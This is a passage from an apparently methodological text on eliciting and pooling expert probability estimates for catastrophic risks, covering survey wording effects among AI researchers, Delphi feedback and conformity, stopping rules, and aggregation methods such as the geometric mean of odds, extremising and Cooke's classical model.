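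### Wording in surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has found that wording strongly affects even experts' forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the group's survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines could do so for every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be similar, but the combined forecasts reached a 50 per cent chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

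In the same survey, AI Impacts worded its question about extinction in different ways. When it asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median was 5 per cent. When it asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause this, the median was 10 per cent. Losing control of AI is one way advances in AI could cause such an outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Different researchers answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a panel given the second wording would have reported twice the risk.

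AI Impacts also asked about dates in two ways. Some researchers gave the probability that a milestone would arrive by a fixed year, and others gave the year by which its arrival would reach a fixed probability. The fixed-year format produced later forecasts. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public about machine consciousness, also gave each respondent only one of these formats. The instructions for the fixed-year version explained what 0, 50 and 100 per cent mean and which side of 50 is "more likely than not", but not how to distinguish 1 per cent from 0.001 per cent.

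A facilitator who changes a question's wording between rounds could mistake the effect of the new wording for a change in the panelists' views. Asking the same question in two formats in the first round would show how much the estimates depend on the format.

### When the argument behind the number is wrong

A panellist can be free of all these biases and still give too low a number because the argument behind it is flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a scientific report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. To get the probability of the catastrophe itself, the reader has to allow for the chance that it isn't:

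P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, here one in a billion. Suppose the argument looks very solid, so that its chance of failing is 1 in 1,000, and that the catastrophe would still be unlikely if it did fail, again 1 in 1,000. Then:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

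The result is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A smaller figure in the report would hardly change the result. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on global catastrophic risks. If a report gave a catastrophe a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, the risk would still be about one in a million after the same allowance for error.

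Most arguments probably have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted. They also split the argument into its theory, model and calculations, any of which can fail. If the probability is 0.999 that the theory is adequate, 0.99 that the model is adequate and 0.999 that the calculations are correct, the argument has about a 1.2 per cent chance of failing, which raises the catastrophe's probability to about 12 in a million.

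A model can produce badly wrong estimates, as it did for the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research. Beard and colleagues report that Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used the same simple model of this risk as Ron Fouchier, but the resulting figures were more than seven orders of magnitude apart, so at least one must be wrong by a factor of more than 3,000.

One objection is that uncertainty about an argument could equally mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. The correction hardly changes moderate probabilities. If the report's estimate had been 10 per cent, the same calculation would have given 9.99 per cent.

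The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. If it were one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the answer would be only two in a billion. Panellists have to guess this number, and anchors and answer boxes will affect that guess like any other. So the formula can't produce a reliable estimate by itself, but it does show that someone who says "1 in 30 million" is claiming that their reasoning is almost certainly right, or that the disaster would be extremely unlikely even if that reasoning were wrong.

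A second, independent argument for safety can greatly lower the estimated risk. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. In the original example, that brings the total risk back down to about two in a billion. But ten Delphi panelists who all rely on the same published calculation have only one argument between them, which the facilitator can discover by reading their rationales.

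### Remedies and the evidence for them

Pilot interviews before the first round let a facilitator find out how experts understand a question. Beard and colleagues describe unpublished interviews in which David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural epidemic that kills a billion people. At first they disputed that this could happen. Manheim pointed to other natural catastrophes, asked for a fundamental reason why disease should be different, and asked them to think through what properties such a disease would need. After that they gave useful answers and agreed reasonably well. One still called the event impossible, but now justified this by saying that public health measures would always be enough to stop it.

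Without the interviews, a questionnaire might have collected zeros from people who refused to consider the question. But an interviewer who challenges only the people who say "impossible" will also push estimates upward, so it would be fairer to press those who give high numbers just as hard. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, interviewed 24 people to develop forecasting questions about AI risk. Using interviews this way avoids pressing anyone on a number.

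A logarithmic scale gives every tenfold change the same amount of space, whereas an ordinary ten-centimetre scale from 0 to 100 per cent fits everything below 1 per cent into the first millimetre. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a scale that placed words near the numbers and added "(almost)" to the most extreme labels to mark very small and very large probabilities. The scale helped medical experts supply the many probabilities needed for a model of the oesophagus, but its single label for very small probabilities can't distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million.

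*The Improbability Scale* proposes stating a probability p as −log₁₀(p), so that 1 in 1,000 becomes 3 and 1 in a million becomes 6. Based on the record at the time, a major failure on the next Space Shuttle launch scored 2.3, or about 1 in 200, while the eventual goal was 6.0. The scale makes such gaps easy to see, but the paper does not test whether people estimate better with it.

*Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) comes closer to a test. Forecasters using a logarithmic scale beat three computational models on a standard score during the 2022 outbreak. But the scale measured the size of the outbreak rather than a probability, and no group used an ordinary scale for comparison. The researchers also suspected that the format strongly influenced the answers and may not have captured what people meant. A logarithmic scale cannot include zero,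 so the facilitator has to choose its lowest value. If the scale runs from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million, its midpoint is 1 in 10,000, which may itself anchor the answers.

Reference events of known frequency give panellists something to compare a small probability with. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues put an American's yearly risk of death at 1 in 3.5 million from terrorism, 1 in 8 million from floods and 1 in 9 million from earthquakes. Karger tried the technique on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who first guessed that the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, compared with a correct figure of around 1 in 50,000.

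She moved closer, but she was one person answering one question, and Karger did not know whether the technique helps on average. He mentioned a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking had produced more accurate estimates of low probabilities, but only a few hundred people had taken part by then and he was unsure whether the result would hold. For a panel on catastrophic risk, the safest course is to spread the reference events evenly from likely to extremely unlikely and to give half the panel a different list. If the two halves give different medians, the list has influenced the answers.

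Facilitators can also ask for a range before a best guess, so that the guess doesn't anchor the range. People's ranges are usually much too narrow. When Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard students for ranges that should have contained the true value 98 per cent of the time, the true value fell outside them more than 40 per cent of the time.

Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tested a four-step procedure on epidemiologists, ecologists and other experts. The experts gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and then said how confident they were that the range contained the true value. After the researchers rescaled the ranges to 80 per cent confidence, 68 per cent of the ranges contained the true value. The experts were still overconfident, but less so than with the usual method, in which the facilitator sets the confidence level in advance.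 In both methods the experts gave the range before the best guess, so the improvement seems to come from asking them to state their own confidence, not from the order of the questions.

Asking for a range instead of a single figure doesn't eliminate partition dependence. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave lower and upper probabilities, and the number of outcomes influenced both. There is also no way to check a range for the probability of a catastrophe as Speirs-Bridge checked the experts' ranges, by comparing them with actual disease rates and animal populations.

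## What happens between the rounds

Delphi panellists learn about each other only from the feedback they read between rounds. If their second estimates are better than their first, they must have learned something from that feedback or thought harder on their own. If they have only moved closer to one another, the panel looks more certain without having better grounds for its estimate.

### What the facilitator sends back

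*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) lists three forms of feedback: the panellists' individual estimates, summary statistics, or a set of arguments. Facilitators often combine them. In the earlier dam example, the engineer who estimated a 10 per cent chance of failure might receive a sheet with her own answer, the panel's median of 4 per cent, the interquartile range of 2 to 10 per cent, and an unsigned paragraph in which the colleague who said 40 per cent explains why he thinks the spillway is too small. She then repeats her estimate or gives a new one.

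Each kind of summary leaves something out. Suppose eight members of a panel of nine put the probability of a disaster at 0.1 per cent and the ninth puts it at 10 per cent. The median and both quartiles are 0.1 per cent. If the facilitator sends back only those figures, the ninth panellist learns that she is far from the others, but they don't learn that anyone disagrees. The range, 0.1 to 10 per cent, shows that the panellists disagree but not how many are on each side. A histogram, a bar chart of how many panellists gave each answer, shows both. It also shows when a panel has split into two groups. If five panellists say 0.1 per cent and five say 10 per cent, the median is 5.05 per cent, which none of them gave.

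Dalkey suspected that the median gave panellists too clear a target, so he proposed telling each of them only where their answer ranked in the group, for example higher than 80 per cent of the answers. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, tried this on 20 general-information questions and found no improvement over sending the median and quartiles.

### Movement towards the median

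A simple rule describes what many panellists do when they see a median:

x' = x + w(m − x)

Here x is a panellist's first estimate, m is the panel's median, and x' is the revised estimate. The weight w lies between 0 and 1. A panellist with w = 0 keeps the first estimate, one with w = 1 adopts the median, and one with w = 0.5 moves halfway to the median.

Suppose five panellists estimate that 90, 110, 300, 400 and 1,000 bridges need repair. The median is 300 and the mean is 380. The two with the highest estimates revise them halfway to the median, to 350 and 650, and the others keep theirs. The mean falls to 300, and the gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrinks from 910 to 560, but the median is still 300.

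Whether the new mean is better depends on the true number. If it is 150, the mean was 230 too high and is now 150 too high. If it is 600, the mean was 220 too low and is now 300 too low. The median's error does not change in either case.

With an odd number of panellists, the median doesn't change when people move toward it without passing it. To improve the median, someone has to cross it. Suppose the panellist who said 110 reads in a colleague's rationale that the usual count leaves out railway bridges, and raises her estimate to 450. The five estimates are now 90, 300, 350, 450 and 650, so the median rises from 300 to 350. A wish to agree with the group could explain a move from 110 to 300, but not to 450.

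In Dalkey's 1968 experiments with students, the group's median became more accurate between the first and second rounds on 89 questions, less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80. To explain the improvement, he divided the students on each question into "holdouts", who kept their first answer, and "swingers", who changed it. On average, the holdouts had been closer to the truth in the first round than the swingers or the group as a whole. If people who know more have a smaller w in the rule, and so hold their position while the others move towards the group's average, that average shifts towards the answers of the better informed.

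This explains only part of what he saw. After the second round, the whole group was more accurate than the holdouts in 125 cases, up from 94. That number should not have risen if the swingers had only been moving towards the group's average, so some of them must have been using other information. Dalkey described two forces on panellists. The "pull of the median" grows with the distance between a panellist's answer and the median. The pull of the truth makes panellists who are further from the right answer move more than others who are equally far from the median. He found both, but the pull of the median was much stronger. More students than he expected moved exactly to the nearest quartile, which suggests that they treated the figures on the sheet as targets.

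The holdouts' accuracy is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. Students were more likely to change an answer the further it was from the median, so the holdouts were mostly people whose answers were already near it. The median tends to be closer to the truth than a typical individual answer, so these students would have been more accurate on average even if none of them had any idea how much they knew.

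### Do the better informed hold their position?

The theory needs to explain how better-informed panelists know to keep their estimates. Dalkey proposed in 1975 that people who know more are more confident, and that confident people change their estimates less. Parenté and Anderson-Parenté adopted this explanation in 1987. The earlier evidence on self-ratings casts doubt on the first claim, since students who rated themselves highly were often no more accurate than the rest. Researchers have also tested the second claim.

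Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005), in *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures*, examined confidence, expertise and majority influence. Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011), in *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts*, asked whether Delphi makes forecasts better or only more alike, and modelled how forecasters of Australian rules football changed their minds.

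Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, applied a similar model to 252 people. Each answered ten yes-or-no questions about coming events, gave a reason and stated a confidence between 50 and 100 per cent. They then saw between 6 and 18 answers with reasons, collected earlier from other people, and could revise their own. Two-thirds of the answers shown always disagreed with the participant's. First-round confidence did not predict who changed an answer, but people who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were more likely to change. Group size did not affect whether the changes improved accuracy. Because every participant was in a minority, the experiment doesn't show how confident people behave when most of the panel agrees with them. But dissenters on a risk panel are also in a minority, and the theory depends on the confident ones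 keeping their answers.

Mulgrave and Ducanis (1975) gave 98 graduate students, most of them schoolteachers, a test of dogmatism and then put them through a three-round Delphi. The dogmatic students changed more answers than the others, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. On almanac questions, the dogmatic students changed 76 per cent of their answers that fell outside the interquartile range in the second round, while the least dogmatic changed 63 per cent. Mulgrave and Ducanis suggested that dogmatic people look for an authority, and that the median was the only one available.

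One of their results does fit the theory. In the second round, the dogmatic students changed fewer answers to questions about schools, which they knew well, than to almanac questions. The difference disappeared by the third round, and the less dogmatic students showed no significant difference in either round.

### One dissenter on a panel of five

Conformity can change an estimate of catastrophic risk much more than it changes a count of bridges. Suppose four panellists say 0.1 per cent and the fifth says 10 per cent. The median is 0.1 per cent and the mean is 2.08 per cent. If the dissenter moves halfway to the median, to 5.05 per cent, the mean almost halves, to 1.09 per cent, although nobody has produced new evidence. If she moves halfway again in the third round, the mean falls to about 0.6 per cent.

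The mean falls further if she thinks in multiples. On a logarithmic scale, 1 per cent is halfway between 10 and 0.1 per cent, so the mean would drop to 0.28 per cent after a single revision. People probably think this way about unfamiliar quantities. The students' first answers to Dalkey's almanac questions sometimes differed by a factor of 10,000, and they followed the pattern expected from people judging ratios rather than absolute differences.

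The dissenter may be right to move toward the majority. If four equally competent people each worked out the answer independently, their agreement is evidence that she has made a mistake. It is much weaker evidence if all four relied on the same published calculation. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, distinguish informational pressure, which comes from treating others' answers as evidence, from normative pressure, the wish to fit in. They conclude that both persist in Delphi even though panellists are anonymous. They also warn that panellists may take a colleague's confidence as a sign of status when it is a poor guide to expertise.

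She can't tell which case she is in from a median and an interquartile range, but she may be able to from the others' rationales. The four others also need to read her rationale before they decide whether to revise their estimates, so the facilitator has to send it to them.

The narrower spread can also make the final estimate look more accurate than it is. Dalkey found that wide disagreement in the first round went with large errors, but between rounds the spread shrank more than the error did. A given amount of disagreement therefore went with a larger error in the second round than in the first, and he concluded that the students had converged too much. For the same reason, a panel's final interquartile range will understate its uncertainty. The first-round spread is usually a better measure of how much independent experts disagree.

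### Experiments with false feedback

Researchers can isolate the group's influence on panellists by misreporting its responses. Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant reported in 1971 that they had done this in a Delphi on the goals of a school of education at the University of Virginia. They falsely told the panellists that others had rated one item highly, and the panellists then raised their own ratings of it.

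Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975), in *Experiments in Delphi Methodology*, tried something similar with 21 participants in a transport planning class. The participants rated nine goals for a new road link, on a scale up to nine, and saw histograms of the group's ratings between rounds. Their mean rating for the goal of keeping construction and operating costs low was 6.14, with fairly good agreement. The organisers then showed them an altered histogram with a markedly different mean.

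A number of participants moved their ratings towards the false mean, rather than ignoring the false figures or exaggerating their own ratings to pull the group back. Once they saw the true second-round ratings, most returned to about where they had started, but the ratings stayed slightly lower than before, with a mean of 5.86 in the last round.

The experiment covered a single goal in a small class and had no control group. Participants were also rating how important something was, and it is reasonable to give weight to what others want in such a rating, but lowering a probability just to meet the group halfway would be an error. So the experiment shows that a histogram alone can lead people to change their answers, but not how often it would sway an expert who has good evidence for her estimate.

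In a questionnaire at the end, the participants who had moved closest to the most common rating reported learning the least from the feedback, and they were less satisfied with the exercise. Scheibe and her colleagues worried that these people had only outwardly agreed and would return to their original views once the Delphi ended.

False feedback also shows how much power a facilitator has. Choosing which of twenty rationales to print, or shortening a dissenter's argument to a single weak sentence, could have a similar effect to inventing a median, and the panellists would have no way to notice. A facilitator can guard against this by publishing the original answers, with names removed, next to the summaries after the last round.

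### Second thoughts, reasons and facts

Some of the improvement between rounds may come from rethinking alone. Dalkey tested this by having two groups answer 20 questions twice without telling them anything about one another's answers.

| Between the first and second rounds | Medians that improved | Unchanged | Medians that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, one day's wait | 9 | 2 | 9 |
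| Median and quartiles sent back (control group for the row above) | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| No feedback, half an hour's wait | 4 | 9 | 7 |

He concluded that rethinking alone did not help and that feedback did. The numbers are too small to be strong evidence. The two groups that had gone without feedback received the usual medians and quartiles before a third round. One then improved on nine questions and got worse on five, but the other improved on six and got worse on six.

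Rowe and Wright (1996) came to a different result when they compared three kinds of group. One received statistics between rounds, another received reasons, and a control group just answered again. Accuracy rose in all three. In Delphi studies without such a control group, an improvement attributed to feedback may therefore come from answering a second time. People who received reasons changed their forecasts less often than those in the other groups, but when they did change, they tended to move in the right direction. Ideally, a panel on catastrophic risk would work the same way, with dissenters changing their estimates because of a good argument and not merely because the group's figure differs from theirs.

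Dalkey's experiments with sharing reasons were discouraging. In one, students whose answers lay outside the interquartile range wrote down their reasons, and the organisers sent a summary to everyone in the group before the third round. A control group saw only medians and quartiles. The group that saw reasons was no more accurate than the control group and improved no more, although an experiment with 20 questions could have detected only a large benefit. In an earlier four-round experiment, in which students also submitted reasons, the answers were most accurate in the second round and then got worse.

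Sharing reasons may have helped little because the students had little knowledge to share. None of them knew how many telephones Africa had, so their reasons were further guesses. Dalkey doubted that there was much to gain from "piling opinion on opinion" and thought that hard information might work better. He and his colleagues tested this by adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles that the students received. Accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount, and the students changed more of their answers.

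Unlike those students, experts often hold facts that their colleagues lack. An engineer who has read the inspection report on a dam can put its findings in her rationale, and the feedback then works more like Dalkey's added fact than like another student's guess. Rowe and Wright therefore advise facilitators to send back the average estimate and a justification from every expert, not just from those at the extremes. But a panel of 272 could produce hundreds of pages of justifications, and a facilitator who cuts them down is again deciding which arguments the panel sees.

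### Discussion before the second estimate

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") lets panellists argue with each other directly. Mark Burgman and colleagues in Australia developed it from Delphi, partly while competing in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored in the early 2010s.

Panellists first investigate the question and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, much as in the four-step procedure that Speirs-Bridge tested. The facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names. The panellists then discuss them in a meeting, by email or on a website. They compare how they have understood the question, cite evidence, and look for reasons why the highest and lowest estimates might be right, but they don't have to reach agreement. Each then gives a second estimate in private, and the facilitator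 combines these, usually by taking the mean.

The discussion removes some of Delphi's protection against dominant people, since participants may know who is speaking, but the second estimate is still private. A panellist who stayed silent while a famous professor dismissed the risk can still write 10 per cent. The discussion also lets panellists ask each other what they meant. In a written Delphi, they can't question whoever wrote a rationale, so a misunderstanding in the first round may last until the third.

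The evidence for IDEA is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how much the discussion itself helps. Victoria Hemming and colleagues (2018) used the protocol to collect forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef and later checked them against what happened. The groups' combined estimates almost always beat individual members' estimates, and estimates improved after the discussion. The researchers thought the improvement came partly from clearing up ambiguous wording. But they compared people's second estimates with their own first ones, and Rowe and Wright's control group shows that people can improve without any contact. To measure what discussion adds, researchers would need to randomly assign some groups to exchange only written reasons and others to answer twice alone.

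In 1968 Dalkey ran an experiment that closely resembled IDEA, but the results were less encouraging. He had 23 people answer 20 questions alone, then answer again after seeing the median and quartiles of the group's answers. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three, after reading a warning about the usual faults of discussions, and gave a third answer privately. The statistical feedback improved the median on eight questions and worsened it on four, while the discussion improved it on nine and worsened it on eight. These people were again pooling guesses about almanac facts, whereas some of the reef forecasters knew a good deal about the reef.

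Asking for ranges may have helped IDEA's panellists as well. In another of Dalkey's groups, 30 people gave a low, a middle and a high estimate for each question, then saw the medians and quartiles of the middle estimates. Between rounds, the median improved on ten questions and got worse on only one, which was the largest improvement in the series. There was no control group here either.

### When to stop

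Facilitators usually stop after a fixed number of rounds, when the panel meets a consensus criterion, or when the answers stop changing.

A fixed number of rounds is the simplest choice and the hardest to abuse. Rowe and Wright recommend two or three. *The Delphi Technique* (1986) reports a six-round experiment in which groups became stable only after the fourth round. Answers can keep converging after they have stopped improving, so the number of rounds needed for stability may differ from the number that gives the best answers. In Dalkey's four-round experiment that included reasons, the answers were best in the second round.

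A consensus criterion based on the width of the range can be nearly meaningless for small probabilities. Scheibe and colleagues give the example of an interquartile range no wider than two units on a ten-unit scale. A facilitator might adapt this to a probability by requiring a range no wider than 2 percentage points. Seven panellists who say 0.001, 0.01, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 1 and 2 per cent would then count as agreeing, because their interquartile range runs from 0.01 to 1 per cent. The upper end is a hundred times the lower, and a government might ignore a risk of 0.01 per cent but spend billions on a risk of 1 per cent. Requiring the upper quartile to be no more than, say, three times the lower would reveal the disagreement.

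Scheibe and colleagues prefer to stop when the distribution of answers is stable, whether or not the panel agrees. To measure stability, the facilitator compares the histograms of two successive rounds and adds up the absolute differences between matching columns. The facilitator then halves the total, because each person who moves changes two columns, and divides by the number of panellists. For one of the nine transport goals, the differences between the first and second rounds added up to 12, or 6 net changes among 21 people, which is 29 per cent. Between the second and third rounds, the change was under 10 per cent.

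One study treated a panel's ratings as stable if they changed by less than 15 per cent between rounds, because about 15 per cent of the people who had already given the most common rating changed theirs anyway. By this measure, a panel that has split into two stable groups is finished, and the facilitator can report the split instead of pressing for agreement.

The measure can miss a large change in the panel's estimate of a catastrophic risk. Suppose the single dissenter on the panel of nine gives up and lowers her estimate from 10 to 0.1 per cent. Only one person in nine, or 11 per cent, has moved, so the panel counts as stable, even though the mean has fallen from 1.2 to 0.1 per cent. For such a panel, a facilitator should also check whether the pooled estimate has stopped moving, and ask anyone who made a large revision what persuaded them.

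Whichever rule the facilitator uses, she has to fix it before seeing the answers. Otherwise she can stop at the round she likes best, or pick a definition of consensus that her panel meets. Ivan Diamond and colleagues reviewed published Delphi studies in 2014 and found that nearly all set out to assess consensus, but many never defined it. Many of those that claimed to have reached consensus had not set a threshold in advance. The most common definition was a percentage of panellists in agreement, but the percentage varied between studies, so "the panel reached consensus" can mean quite different things in two papers.

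Two reporting guidelines from 2024 are meant to correct this. ACCORD, which was itself developed using a modified Delphi, covers consensus methods in biomedicine. Under it, researchers should report how they defined consensus and when they chose the definition, how they selected the panel, what feedback they gave panellists between rounds, and how they kept answers anonymous. DELPHISTAR covers Delphi studies in the health and social sciences more broadly. Following a guideline makes a study easier to judge but doesn't make its estimate more accurate. Neither guideline was written mainly for panels that estimate the probability of a disaster. Readers of such a panel's report also need every panellist's first and last estimates, listed without names, so that they can see whether a lower figure reflects many people changing their minds or one dissenter giving way.

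## Turning many estimates into one

After the last round, the facilitator has a list of estimates and usually has to report a single number. The rule for combining the estimates can change that number more than all the revisions between rounds. Suppose five experts put the probability of a catastrophe this century at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent. The median is 0.1 per cent, but the arithmetic mean is 2.2 per cent, about 22 times as high.

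A third common rule is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, o = p/(1 − p), so 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The facilitator multiplies the n experts' odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back to a probability:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = O / (1 + O)

For the five experts this gives 0.102 per cent. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, or logits, gives the same answer, so forecasters also call the rule logit averaging. It agrees with the median here only because the answers are evenly spaced, each ten times the one before. The rules separate when one expert changes her answer:

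| The five answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0.10% |
| Highest is 50% instead of 10% | 10.2% | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| Lowest is 1 in a billion instead of 0.001% | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0.016% |

The expert who said 10 per cent accounts for 90 per cent of the arithmetic mean, and the most sceptical expert has almost no effect on it. Both very high and very low estimates affect the geometric mean of odds. A single answer of zero makes it zero, so the facilitator has to replace zeros with some small number, and the choice of that number affects the result.

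### Is the highest estimate a signal or an error?

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each rule gives the correct probability. Averaging is correct when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. If each of the five experts has a different model of the danger, and exactly one model is right, with equal chances for each, the probability of catastrophe is the average, 2.2 per cent. However confident the sceptics are, the 10 per cent model still has a one-in-five chance of being right.

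This favours the mean for decisions based on expected losses. If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the five models imply expected losses of $1 million, $10 million, $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion, which average $2.2 billion. A $500 million precaution that removed the risk would be worth buying based on the mean, but not based on the median of $100 million. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1 per cent from one expert and 10 per cent from another and has no idea whom to trust. The mean is 5.5 per cent, while the geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 3.2 per cent.

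The mean also keeps the estimates for separate causes consistent with the total. Suppose two experts agree that the risk of extinction is 10.1 per cent, but one attributes 10 points of it to pandemics and 0.1 to AI, and the other does the reverse. The mean is 5.05 per cent for each cause, which adds up to 10.1. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1.04 per cent for each, or 2.1 in total, although both experts put the total at 10.1.

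The case against the mean rests on a different explanation of the disagreement. Suppose the evidence supports 0.1 per cent and all five experts have seen it, but they make random errors when they turn it into a number, as likely to be a hundred times too high as a hundred times too low. The highest answer is 9.9 percentage points above the truth and the lowest is 0.099 points below it, so the errors don't cancel and the mean is 22 times too high. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, describe this as compression at the ends of the probability scale. It does not affect the median, or the average of the log-odds if the errors are symmetrical on that scale.

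One argument for averaging log-odds is that they measure the strength of evidence, so, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, their average represents the view of an imaginary expert whose evidence is of average strength. Another is that pooling before or after a shared update gives the same result. If a near miss leads all five experts to multiply their odds by ten, the pooled figure is 1.0 per cent either way. With the arithmetic mean, it is 12.6 per cent if the experts update first and 18.5 per cent if the facilitator updates the pooled figure. Defenders of the mean can reply that the order should matter, because a near miss should also raise the credibility of the experts who thought one likely.

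The estimates alone can't show which explanation is right, but the experts' rationales may. If the expert who said 10 per cent describes a route to disaster that the others didn't consider, her answer is probably a signal. If she has misplaced a decimal point, the median is the safer choice.

### Extremising

A pooled estimate can also be too cautious. If every forecaster says 60 per cent, each for a different reason, someone who knew all the reasons could be much more confident than 60 per cent. Baron and his colleagues suggest that forecasters who know they lack information keep their answers closer to 50 per cent than the full evidence would justify. Extremising corrects for this by moving the pooled probability away from 50 per cent:

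t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

If a is 1, nothing changes. If a is 2.5, 60 per cent becomes 73 per cent.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a version of this on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people and found that it outperformed several widely used rules. Baron's team searched for the value of *a* that gave the best Brier scores on 80 two-outcome questions about international events. They split the forecasters by their self-rated expertise on each question.

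| Forecasters and rule | Best a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Others, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Others, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The experts' estimates needed less extremising, which would make sense if the experts thought they were missing less information. But the researchers chose the value of a after seeing the outcomes. They also left out a question they considered misleading, where the mean was on the wrong side of 50 per cent and extremising would have made the estimate worse. A facilitator should therefore expect a smaller gain on new questions than the researchers found.

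On 847 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. Giving recent forecasts more weight made a bigger difference than the choice of rule. Without that weighting, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.130. Extremising with a = 2.5 improved the Brier score by only 0.001 and worsened a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Fitting the value of a to the last 100 questions and using it on the next ones was about as accurate as not extremising.

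Other results are mixed too. The model in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) implies that moving a combined forecast slightly towards 0 or 1 is more likely to help than harm, though it isn't guaranteed to help on any particular question. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which pools repeated forecasts by language models, logit averaging did not consistently beat the arithmetic mean. The paper also notes that only the arithmetic mean is guaranteed to have a Brier score no worse than the average score of the individual forecasts.

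These tests provide little evidence about forecasts of rare catastrophes. The geopolitical questions concerned events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office, and the Metaculus data contained no forecast below 1 per cent. The Brier score also barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If a type of event happens 2.2 per cent of the time, a forecaster who always says 0.1 per cent scores on average only 0.00045 points worse than one who always says 2.2 per cent. On Metaculus, the gap between the Brier scores of the mean and the geometric mean of odds was about thirteen times as large.

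Extremising may even move a small probability in the wrong direction. With the best values of a for self-rated experts, the five experts' mean falls from 2.2 per cent to about 1 in 10,000, and their median from 0.1 per cent to about 1 in 220,000. That makes sense only if an expert with no evidence would have said 50 per cent. For an unprecedented disaster she might have started at 1 in 10,000, and evidence might have raised her to 0.1 per cent. Tammet and his colleagues give the correct formula for two experts who share a starting probability π and have independent evidence:

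pooled odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π

Suppose both experts say 0.1 per cent. If they started from a probability π of 50 per cent, the pooled probability is about 1 in a million. If π is 0.01 per cent, the pooled probability is about 1 per cent, ten thousand times higher. A facilitator who doesn't know where her experts started can't tell which result is right. Delphi also weakens the general case for extremising, because panellists who have read each other's rationales have less separate evidence to combine.

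### Cooke's classical model

All these rules give every expert equal weight. In 1988, the mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues proposed the classical model, which weights experts by their performance on seed questions. The experts don't know the answers to these questions, but the facilitator does or soon will.

For each seed question, the expert gives three values: a 5th percentile, which she thinks the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a 50th percentile or median, and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. If she is well calibrated, the truth should fall in them about 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time. The calibration score measures how far the actual shares differ from these:

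D = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

calibration score = probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2qD

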